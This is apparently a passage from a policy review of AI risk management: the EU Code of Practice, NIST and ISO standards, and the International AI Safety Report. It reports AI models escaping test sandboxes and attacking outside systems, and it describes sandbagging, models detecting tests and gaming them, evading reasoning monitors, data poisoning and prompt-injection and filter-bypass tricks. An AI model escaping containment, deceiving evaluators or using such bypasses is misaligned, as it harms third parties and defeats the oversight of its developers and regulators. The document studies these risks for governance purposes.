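In 2023 the UK government only suggested that companies check their safeguards and report risks before and after mitigation. A company that signs the Code commits to doing both. After release, it must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can compare the risks themselves. This requirement, again, doesn't apply if the model is no riskier than an earlier one. The company can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

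These tests measure a safeguard's effect on one model, not on the public, because nobody has to find out whether blocked users succeed with another company's model. Companies already collect some of the information needed to find this out, since the Code suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as one method for its third commitment. But the Code doesn't require them to combine this information with the test results.

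The Code also does not require companies to test governance measures, such as risk committees and incident reporting, although its glossary counts them among the mitigations for systemic risk. The testing requirements in Appendix 3.3 cover only safety mitigations, and those in Appendix 4.5 cover only security. A company could therefore have to show that its filter resists jailbreaks, but not that a board committee makes anything safer. The closest the Code comes to requiring such evidence is a suggestion that anonymous staff surveys can indicate a healthy attitude to risk.

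The Code's drafters list eight kinds of safeguard as examples but don't rank them by how well they work. They define "best practice" as whatever model providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, so the term depends on how effective providers believe a method to be. In a recital, the drafters describe finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge", and they encourage companies to use other methods if these can be shown to be at least as safe.

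Most of the resulting evidence will stay private. Companies send full model reports to the AI Office but give the public only summaries, from which they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may soon have a better collection of before-and-after results than any researcher has, but outsiders won't be able to pool or check those results unless the office publishes them in some form.

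### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

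The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies follow the safety chapter, because most of the 21 signatories are smaller firms and the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Companies that haven't signed still have to obey the Act, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a signatory complies with the Act.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

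Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, fine their makers, and order a company to correct a problem or take a model off the market. For models that were already on sale when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement does not begin until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The first test came before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from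 a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the Code, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the blog post could have come first without OpenAI missing the deadline.

Mätzler notes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for makers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models.

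In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. By late November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

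On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so it has not yet found that either company broke the Act.

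It may struggle to do so, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. The Code applies more clearly to development. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should manage risks before a model goes on sale, and they commit to reporting serious incidents at every stage of a model's life. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine companies only under the Act.

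The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including safety test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that one of the groups, Pour Demain, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began.

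The Commission's questions could produce some of the first official evidence on whether a listed measure works. Signatories are supposed to run models inside sandboxes, isolated environments that keep a model away from other systems, to reduce the risk that it copies itself elsewhere. The summer's incidents show that isolation can fail, but not how often it does. Four failures would be a rate of 1% if there were 400 risky tests, but 0.001% if there were 400,000. The Commission has asked for the number of incidents, but to calculate the failure rate it would also need the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. To find out how much sandboxes help, it would need to know how often models reach outside systems without them.

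## Risk management standards: NIST, ISO and the Berkeley profile

Developers who follow the EU Code identify a risk, estimate it, reduce it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other industries have used this sequence for decades, and several of the standards bodies that described it have adapted it to AI since 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have joint standards, and companies can be certified against one of them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have adapted this advice to general-purpose models, and their version is the fifth of the six frameworks that Uuk and colleagues named.

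### What a certificate covers

Most of these documents are management standards, which set requirements for how an organisation works, whereas a product standard sets requirements for the thing it sells. A product standard for ladders might set the weight a rung must bear, which a laboratory can check by loading the rung. A management standard would require the ladder factory to train its staff, record complaints and correct the causes of defects, which an auditor checks by interviewing people and reading records. The factory could pass while making weak ladders if it set a low target for strength and met it every time.

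Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads and pays invoices for small businesses. A fraudster might send an invoice with hidden text that instructs the assistant to pay the money into his own account, a trick known as prompt injection. An auditor certifying the company's management system would check that the company has listed this danger, made a named person responsible for it, chosen a safeguard and recorded its reasons, and that managers review the results, but would not normally test the assistant by sending it such an invoice.

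The certificate therefore means that the company has a process for dealing with fraud and follows it. This is useful to know, because a company that never looked for a risk is unlikely to have reduced it. But a careful process can still lead to bad decisions if the company's estimates are wrong.

### NIST's four functions

NIST released its framework on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST says more than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months. The framework is meant for organisations of every size and in every industry, and NIST does not certify those that follow it. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can also apply to a single AI system.

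Govern is about rules and responsibilities. The invoice company would decide who can stop a launch, keep an inventory of its AI systems, protect whistleblowers and test its incident response plan. In its Playbook of suggested actions for the framework, NIST advises organisations to set up ways to "regularly review the efficacy of risk management processes", and to name who will do this and who will correct the process if it isn't working.

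Under Map, the company works out who will use the assistant, for what purpose, and what could go wrong. It decides how much risk it will tolerate and estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm.

Under Measure, the organization chooses tests, beginning with the most serious risks, and records any risks that it cannot or will not measure. It might send the assistant 500 doctored invoices and count how many the assistant pays. It should also regularly assess whether its existing safeguards work. The last category under Measure concerns the tests themselves: "Feedback about efficacy of measurement is gathered and assessed." A precise test can still miss a risk. If the testers wrote all 500 invoices in English and half of the clients' suppliers write in Polish, a good score could be misleading.

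Under Manage, the company decides whether to go ahead and how to respond to each risk. It can mitigate the risk with a safeguard, transfer it to an insurer, avoid it by dropping a feature, or accept it. It also needs a way to switch the assistant off.

NIST therefore tells organisations to check that their measures work, but it doesn't specify how well a measure has to work or rank measures by the evidence for them. Much of the Playbook consists of questions for an organisation to answer, such as how far a system's performance may drift from its starting level before this becomes unacceptable. NIST could hardly give one answer for both a hospital and a video game maker, but leaving the answer open means that companies with very different levels of safety can follow the same advice, as with the EU Code.

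### ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001

ISO and the IEC published two standards on managing AI in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risks, and companies can't obtain a certificate for following it. It adapts ISO 31000, a risk management standard for any organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and independent firms audit companies against it. It has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. A company adopts a policy, assesses its risks, chooses controls (measures that change a risk), audits itself and corrects what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company has to justify leaving any out.

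Both the choice of controls and the checks on them depend on how well the controls work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led review, points out that risk management standards require companies to consider the "operating effectiveness" of their controls, including the possibility that they fail. If the invoice company relies on employees to approve payments, it has to consider how often they approve a fraudulent one. The standards don't provide a figure for this.

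They also define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, much as the AI Act does. If the invoice company's contract makes clients bear all losses from fraud, a large theft might hardly affect the company's own objectives, but it would be a serious harm under Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues rely on Guide 51 for this reason when they discuss safety. ISO/IEC 42001 reduces the problem by requiring companies to also assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society.

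Guide 51 also comes closer than the other standards to ranking measures. It tells designers to make the product inherently safe first, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. The reasoning is that a design feature tends to keep working, while a guard can break and users may ignore a warning. An inherently safe invoice assistant could pay only accounts that the client had already entered. A filter for hidden text would be a guard, and a paragraph about fraud in the manual would be a warning.

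This order comes from long experience with machinery, and the earliest safeguard may not be the most effective one for AI models. Removing dangerous material from training data resembles inherently safe design, since the model never learns the material. Ziosi and colleagues say early evidence suggests that this can keep a model ignorant of complex scientific subjects but does not reliably prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

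### The Berkeley profile

In NIST's vocabulary, a profile adapts the framework to a particular kind of system or industry. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile for general-purpose models in 2023 and revised it in January 2025 as version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The profile is mainly for developers of the largest models and adds advice under NIST's headings.

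These developers need separate advice because they don't know what people will use their models for. The invoice company can easily list its assistant's users and purposes, but the developer of the underlying model may have thousands of customers, each with a different product. Barrett and colleagues say a company should take on a task if it has much better information or abilities for it than the others in the chain. The model's developer would test whether the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, and the invoice company would test whether obeying them can lead to a payment.

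They describe nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

- consider the other steps in every major decision on whether to develop or release a model;
- take responsibility for the tasks that the company is best placed to do;
- set thresholds for unacceptable risk;
- identify foreseeable uses and misuses, and their effects;
- work out whether the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm;
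- have red teams look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses;
- keep track of important risks even if nobody can measure them yet;
- apply controls throughout the model's life, such as independent audits, gradual scaling up and staged release;
- report risks to customers, regulators and other outsiders.

The fifth step includes a danger that few makers of ordinary software face. If banks, hospitals and power companies all build on the same model, a flaw in it could make their systems fail at the same time. The seventh step contrasts with OpenAI's policy, which tracks an ability only if its risk is measurable. Ignoring risks that a developer can't measure probably wouldn't make its model safer.

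Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers record which controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did. This would help an outsider spot a weak argument, but a developer could comply by writing that it chose a filter because its competitors use filters. The full profile includes NIST's category on the efficacy of measurement, but the nine minimum steps do not, so a developer can complete them without checking whether its tests are effective.

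Version 1.1 gives developers more reason to check whether their safeguards work. It adds material on sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test, and on models that recognise their own situation. If a model behaves well only because it detects a test, a safeguard may seem to have worked even though there was no bad behaviour for it to prevent.

The researchers also published a retrospective test, in which they applied their guidance to existing models. Such a test can identify advice that is unclear or impossible to follow, but it can't show whether developers who follow the advice produce safer models.

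### Agents

Version 1.1 listed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, among the subjects for future work. The Berkeley centre published a separate profile for them in February 2026, which applies NIST's four functions to agents. Because agents act as well as answer, it is important to decide how much they may do alone, which tools they can use and who can stop them. The invoice assistant is an agent. Hidden text that makes a chatbot give a wrong answer can make an agent with access to a bank account send money.

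The US government issued more specific advice in October 2026, after incidents that summer in which models attacked outside systems during tests. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.) The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that bypass its operator's rules or safeguards.

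Two of the practices are about whether safeguards work. Organisations should validate their monitors for unexpected activity, and verify and strengthen an agent's containment before letting it resume work after an incident. The second is useful because an organisation can learn something definite from a failure. If an agent escaped through a misconfigured network connection, staff can repeat the attempt after the repair to see whether they closed that route, though there may be others.

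NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 participants discussed topics including gaps in preparedness. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and may develop new resources for model developers.

### One risk through the whole cycle

The invoice fraud shows how the steps fit together and where a company has to provide something that the standards don't. Suppose that the company has 2,000 clients and that its managers decided in advance to tolerate losses of up to €100,000 a year from this kind of fraud. With these and other invented figures, its records might look like this:

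| Step | What the company records | Where this comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Hidden text makes the assistant pay a fraudster | Red team, reports of fraud elsewhere |
| Estimate | 2,000 attacks × 5% success × €4,000 = €400,000 a year | Fraud statistics, the company's own tests |
| Treat | A client's employee must approve each payment to a new account | The company's choice among several options |
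| Re-estimate | €400,000 × (1 − *e*) | **No standard supplies *e*** |
| Monitor | Thefts and blocked attacks each month | Clients' reports, the assistant's logs |

The €400,000 is the inherent risk, the risk before any safeguard. In the Playbook, NIST describes multiplying impact by likelihood as the usual way to calculate it. The figure is above the limit, so the company must act. It could buy insurance, but this would only change who pays for the thefts. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such transfers from their definition of mitigation because transfers don't reduce harm. The company therefore decides to require approval for new accounts.

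It then has to estimate the residual risk, which depends on *e*, the share of thefts that the approval step prevents. If *e* is 90%, the residual risk is €40,000 a year, and the company can go ahead. If *e* is 50%, the residual risk is €200,000, which is twice the limit. The safeguard is good enough only if *e* is at least 75%. A company that guessed 90% and a company that guessed 50% could have equally complete records, and an auditor who only checked that they had followed the process might approve both.

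The company could measure *e* with an experiment. With its clients' consent, it could send 400 doctored invoices that direct payment to its own account, and randomly choose half of them to go through the approval step. Suppose 10 of the 200 invoices without the step succeed and 2 of the 200 with it do. That is an 80% reduction, but the sample is so small that the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 96%. With 4,000 invoices and the same success rates, the range would be about 68% to 88%. Even then, the company couldn't be confident that the safeguard reaches 75%. Employees who have agreed to a test may also be more alert than usual, which would make the safeguard look better than it is.

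Monitoring can correct a bad estimate of *e*. The company should expect about 10 thefts in the first six months if *e* is 80%, and about 25 if it is 50%. But the number of thefts also depends on the number of attacks. If fraudsters sent twice as many doctored invoices, there would be about 20 thefts even if *e* were 80%. The company therefore has to count blocked attacks too. Fraudsters may also learn to imitate suppliers that a client's employees recognise, so *e* could fall over time. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In the agency's view, the proof supports a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

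Invoice fraud is easy to monitor because it happens often and victims complain to the company. Monitoring reveals far less about rare disasters, such as a biological weapons attack.

### Methods from aviation and nuclear power

Siméon Campos and colleagues argue that AI companies should nevertheless manage such risks as other dangerous industries do. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), they propose that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable and then translate this into pairs of thresholds. The first threshold in each pair is for a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and the second is for how strong the safeguards must be once the model reaches that score. The invoice company might require an approval step that stops at least 75% of doctored invoices once their success rate reaches 5%. This is better than promising "stronger safeguards",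 because the company has to say how well the safeguards must work, which somebody can check.

Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of other industries with limits on the risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the aviation limit. AI developers mostly set their own limits, based on what a model can do instead of how much harm is likely to result.

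The main objection is that these methods need data on failures, and AI developers have very little. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for the most severe risks, and that there are none relevant to a loss of control over an AI system. Many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they contain the events that attracted attention, which are not necessarily the most common or most harmful. Engineers in older industries know the limits of their safeguards from long use, but the review calls the evidence on how well controls work for frontier AI "severely limited".

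The objection is sound, but it overstates how much the older industries know. Engineers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure from the failure rates of parts, not by counting crashes. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, a rate that a laboratory can check, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure of this kind, which is 10,000 aircraft flying day and night for 34 years.

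The calculation depends on the parts failing independently, which is also what Kolt wanted from safeguards. In 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three of its hydraulic systems over Iowa when debris from one broken engine cut through them. AI developers can also measure how parts of a system perform, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or a reviewer overlooks one. But unlike hydraulic systems, AI safeguards face attackers who deliberately look for a request that gets past all of them at once, so multiplying their failure rates could badly underestimate the danger.

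Researchers are nevertheless trying to build similar models for AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method by Malcolm Murray and others that breaks an attack into steps and estimates how often each step succeeds without AI. It then uses test scores to estimate how much an AI model would help, and combines the results into an overall figure. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk. It makes the assumptions visible, so people can argue about each one. Its weak point is the connection between test scores and real attacks, which Ziosi and colleagues consider hard to establish.

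The review covers every stage from planning to mitigation and lists 39 open problems. In 19 of them, frontier AI conflicts with established risk management or strains it. In 12, people broadly agree about what to do but don't do it well. In the remaining eight, experts do not agree on the science. One of these is how to describe the effectiveness of controls that have hardly been used. Another problem is how to add risks together. A model could be just below the limit for each of five risks, and companies rarely explain in their policies whether the total is acceptable.

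The review's 29 authors proposed no solutions and did not necessarily endorse every point. They include two people who worked with Campos on his framework and two who worked on the Berkeley profile, so some of the people who most want AI companies to adopt these methods agree that the methods don't yet work properly for frontier AI.

### Whether certified organisations do better

Nobody appears to have compared the harm caused by companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the harm caused by similar companies without one. The standard only came out in December 2023, and certified companies were probably more careful than others to begin with. A researcher would also need an outcome that both groups record in the same way.

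The evidence on older management standards is better. In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel published a study of ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than those that didn't, and the survivors' sales and workforces grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. The safety result is modest, but ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard.

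Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel later studied one that is, OHSAS 18001, a management standard for health and safety at work that ISO has since replaced. American workplaces that were already safer were more likely to get certified, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the standard's effect. The researchers allowed for this and still found that certified workplaces went on to have about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

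Certifying a process can therefore accompany a reduction in harm, even though auditors don't test the product. But workplace injuries are frequent, and American employers have to record them. A factory that has ten accidents a year can see which machine causes them, change it and check whether accidents fall the next year. The invoice company could learn in the same way. Catastrophes that have never happened provide no such feedback, so ISO/IEC 42001 is more likely to help with common harms than with the disasters that frontier safety policies are meant to prevent.

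Incident reports don't automatically lead to learning either. Ziosi and colleagues cite research finding that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response. The workplace results may depend on managers acting on what they record.

### European standards and NIST's revision

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These standards are mainly for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, while developers of general-purpose models can use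 the Code of Practice.

The first came out in October 2026, too late to stop the high-risk duties from being postponed. Copying the ISO standards would have been quicker, but the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas standards in the ISO 31000 tradition start from the organisation's own objectives.

The European standards could set a test and a passing score, as standards for ladders do, or they could leave both to the provider. If they leave both to the provider, the law would presume that it complies even though no outsider has judged whether its threshold is strict enough.

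NIST is revising its framework, but the 2023 version was still current in December 2026. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes don't address whether the measures work. They would somewhat complicate the Berkeley profile, which follows NIST's categories one by one, including one on workforce diversity, and treats disinformation as a major risk. In April 2026, NIST released a plan for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

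New vocabulary complicates matters further. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term. NIST's topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*, but the framework it lists is still the AI Risk Management Framework.

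The American documents now use "superintelligence" for fairly ordinary products, although developers usually reserve the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The bank regulator OCC (2026), for instance, applies it to systems that make credit decisions, detect fraud and answer customers' questions. Readers who search for "AI" will miss the newest documents, and readers who do find them may think they concern a distant future.

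A current NIST project could help supply the missing effect sizes. On 24 November, the agency asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about uplift studies. Running these studies with and without a safeguard would give developers an estimate of *e* for dangers they can't measure by waiting for victims to report harm.

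## The International AI Safety Report's review of technical measures

The last of the six documents that Uuk and colleagues named, the interim International Scientific Report of May 2024, reviews research on general-purpose AI. It describes what researchers knew about the risks and about technical methods for reducing them, and leaves policy to governments, whereas the other five documents advise companies or regulators on what to do. It is the least like a framework of the six, but it contains the most information about whether particular measures work.

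### Who commissions and writes the series

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 commissioned this series of reports. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has ultimate responsibility for the content. Seventy-five experts worked for six months on the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, which commented on the draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The panel for the second edition had members from 29 nations, which no longer included the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

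Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although the experts cited a lot of company research. By 2026, 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were reviewing drafts. Readers can see which evidence comes from industry in an update to the series, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put an asterisk beside any reference published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors working for one.

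The treatment of watermarks shows how the series differs from a list of recommendations. The UK government advised companies to mark AI-generated material in several ways at once. The interim report did not say whether companies should use watermarks. It explained how they work, warned that moderately skilled people can get round them, and compared them to fingerprints, which criminals can easily avoid leaving but which still help detectives.

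They also left out political, legal and social measures. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel, wanted the next edition to cover regulation and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2026 edition does cover company policies, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but Bengio and colleagues still make no specific policy recommendations.

### What each method could assure in 2024

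The experts concluded that "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm". They added that existing methods had not reliably prevented even overtly harmful output in real use.

Developers mostly train a model to behave well by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more of what the raters liked. According to Bengio and his co-authors, approval is an imperfect measure of whether an answer benefits people. Several popular chatbots, for example, sometimes agreed with users regardless of the truth. The experts concluded that no training method could ensure that a model would be harmless in all circumstances.

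In adversarial training, developers write attacks on a model and train it to resist them. This helps against known attacks, but attackers could typically find others with "low to moderate effort". In some experiments, the training made language models more vulnerable to attacks it had not covered.

The experts rated monitoring slightly more favorably. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs could significantly reduce the risk of some failures, though attackers could also get past them. The experts considered human reviewers essential for high-stakes decisions but too slow for a chatbot with millions of users.

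Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. If it succeeded, a developer might be able to check whether a model would behave dangerously without trying every possible request. But studying a model's internal computations was not yet as useful in practice as other ways of analysing models. Researchers had also documented "interpretability illusions", in which a technique produces a misleading account of how a model works.

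The experts described most evaluations as spot checks that offer no quantitative guarantee of safety. Red teaming, for instance, can show that a model is able to produce a dangerous answer, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use or how much harm would follow.

Nearly all these verdicts are about what a method fails to guarantee. That matters when somebody claims to have made a model safe, but it is less helpful for choosing between measures. A seat belt doesn't guarantee that a driver will survive a crash either, but a transport ministry needs to know how many deaths seat belts prevent.

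### What had changed by 2026

| Method | Interim report, May 2024 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Limited reliability | Effective, but can make models flatter or deceive |
| Adversarial training | Attackers get round it with low to moderate effort | Effective, but attackers still find ways round it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Significantly reduce some risks, but open to attack | Very effective, but still open to some attacks |
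| Interpretability | Not yet competitive in practice | Rarely competitive; little use in products |
| Tests before release | Spot checks that often miss hazards | Harder to do reliably than a year earlier |

Some of the improvement may be in the wording. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues include a table that lists at least one advantage and one drawback for each of 17 technical safeguards, so even weak methods are described partly in positive terms. There is better evidence of progress in robustness. Developers report that prompt injections, such as the hidden text in the doctored invoices, succeed less often against their new models, but an attacker who has ten tries still succeeds about half the time.

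That figure also depends heavily on whether the tester counts single tries or sets of ten. If every try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%, because 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly a half. A developer could truthfully say that its model resists 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who kept trying would probably get in. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later tries may be more likely to succeed than their first.

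In the 2025 update, however, Bengio and colleagues cite signs that getting round safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave when a user enters a particular phrase. "Unlearning", which suppresses dangerous knowledge that a model already has, looked unreliable in 2024. Researchers have since shown that anyone who can download and retrain a model can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Removing the dangerous material before training seems to last longer.

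Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a new monitoring technique is to check these steps for signs of a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues call this an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning. But if a developer uses the monitor's findings to train the model, it may stop showing the signs while still behaving the same way.

Evaluation has clearly become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. This can make safety training look more effective than it is. A filter on users' requests is less vulnerable to this problem, because testers can measure how many dangerous requests it stops without relying on the model's behaviour.

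The 2026 edition also describes sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do. This is almost true by definition, since an agent that can't reach the outside world can't damage it. But it holds only if the sandbox works, and the later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that sandboxes can fail.

### Layers of safeguards

Since 2024, the experts have recommended considering several methods at once, because no single one is reliable. They call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a stack of slices may have none that go all the way through. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infectious disease. An AI developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for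 misuse after release.

As with Kolt's diversification, the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one filter checks requests, another checks answers, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first filter misses 100. If the failures are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of requests succeed.

But the second filter has to deal with exactly the requests that fooled the first, and these may be unusually deceptive. The result depends on how many of the 100 it misses:

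| Second filter misses | Harmful requests that succeed | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 60 of the 100 | 6% | 46% |
| All 100 | 10% | 65% |

The last column assumes that the ten tries are independent. In all three cases, the second filter could miss 10% of harmful requests overall, so the developer has to test it on the requests that the first filter missed.

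Two filters could easily share a weakness. Bengio and colleagues list requests in Morse code among the tricks that have worked on AI models, though many newer models resist them. If neither filter recognises Morse code, a request that asks for its answer in Morse code will get past both. The 2025 update also cites research in which attacks defeated several layers of safeguards because they were designed to break each layer in turn.

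For biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding controls on the materials an attacker would need. Someone who gets a coded message past a filter would still have to buy those materials. They also want society to prepare for failures, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. They think layering safeguards does less against what they call systemic risks, such as job losses.

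More layers also block more harmless requests. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 2% of them, and their mistakes are independent, together they block almost 4%. A developer that keeps adding filters will eventually annoy many honest users, and the benefit may be small if the filters tend to miss the same attacks.

### Why company frameworks remain uncertain

Bengio and colleagues also cover company safety frameworks in the 2026 edition and call their effectiveness "uncertain". Outsiders have done little to assess whether companies comply, partly because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist.

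Only the first of these problems will go away with time. The oldest policies were three years old in September 2026, but companies keep rewriting them, so an evaluator may have only about a year of experience with any one version. Without a standard for audits, two auditors could examine different things at the same company and reach opposite conclusions.

Solving all three problems would still only show whether companies follow their frameworks, and few companies seem to be checking whether the frameworks work. The 2025 update describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in a G7 scheme for reporting how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Other research found that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. Such a company could have an incident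 that its policy was meant to prevent and never revise the policy.

Some evidence suggests that the policies affect what companies do. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The policies are meant to work this way, but fear of a scandal might have led the companies to do the same without them. Nobody knows whether the extra safeguards have prevented an attack.

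Compliance probably also varies by measure. The update cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on identifying AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The last result is worrying because anyone who steals the weights can remove most of the other safeguards.

### Is a verdict in words enough?

Uuk and colleagues' criticism is only partly fair to the interim report. The report did evaluate technical methods one by one, with references, but it used no common scale, gave hardly any figures for how much a method reduces risk, and did not rank the methods. In a note at the end, Bengio hoped that the next edition would sometimes be more explicit about how compelling a piece of research is, given its methods.

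The 2026 edition goes further. It makes the effectiveness of risk management one of its three central questions, and its table has a brief verdict on every safeguard. But a regulator deciding whether to require adversarial training or filters will learn only that the first is "effective" and the second "very effective", not whether the difference is 5 percentage points or 50.

One defence is that the evidence doesn't allow anything more exact. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods. If one team's filter stops 95% of a list of old jailbreaks and another's stops 60% of the attacks that professionals devise in a month, the results don't show which filter is better, because the first test was easier. Models and attacks also change so quickly that a ranking could be out of date before a regulator could use it. In 2024, the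 experts added that some problems, such as bias and misinformation, may be impossible to quantify.

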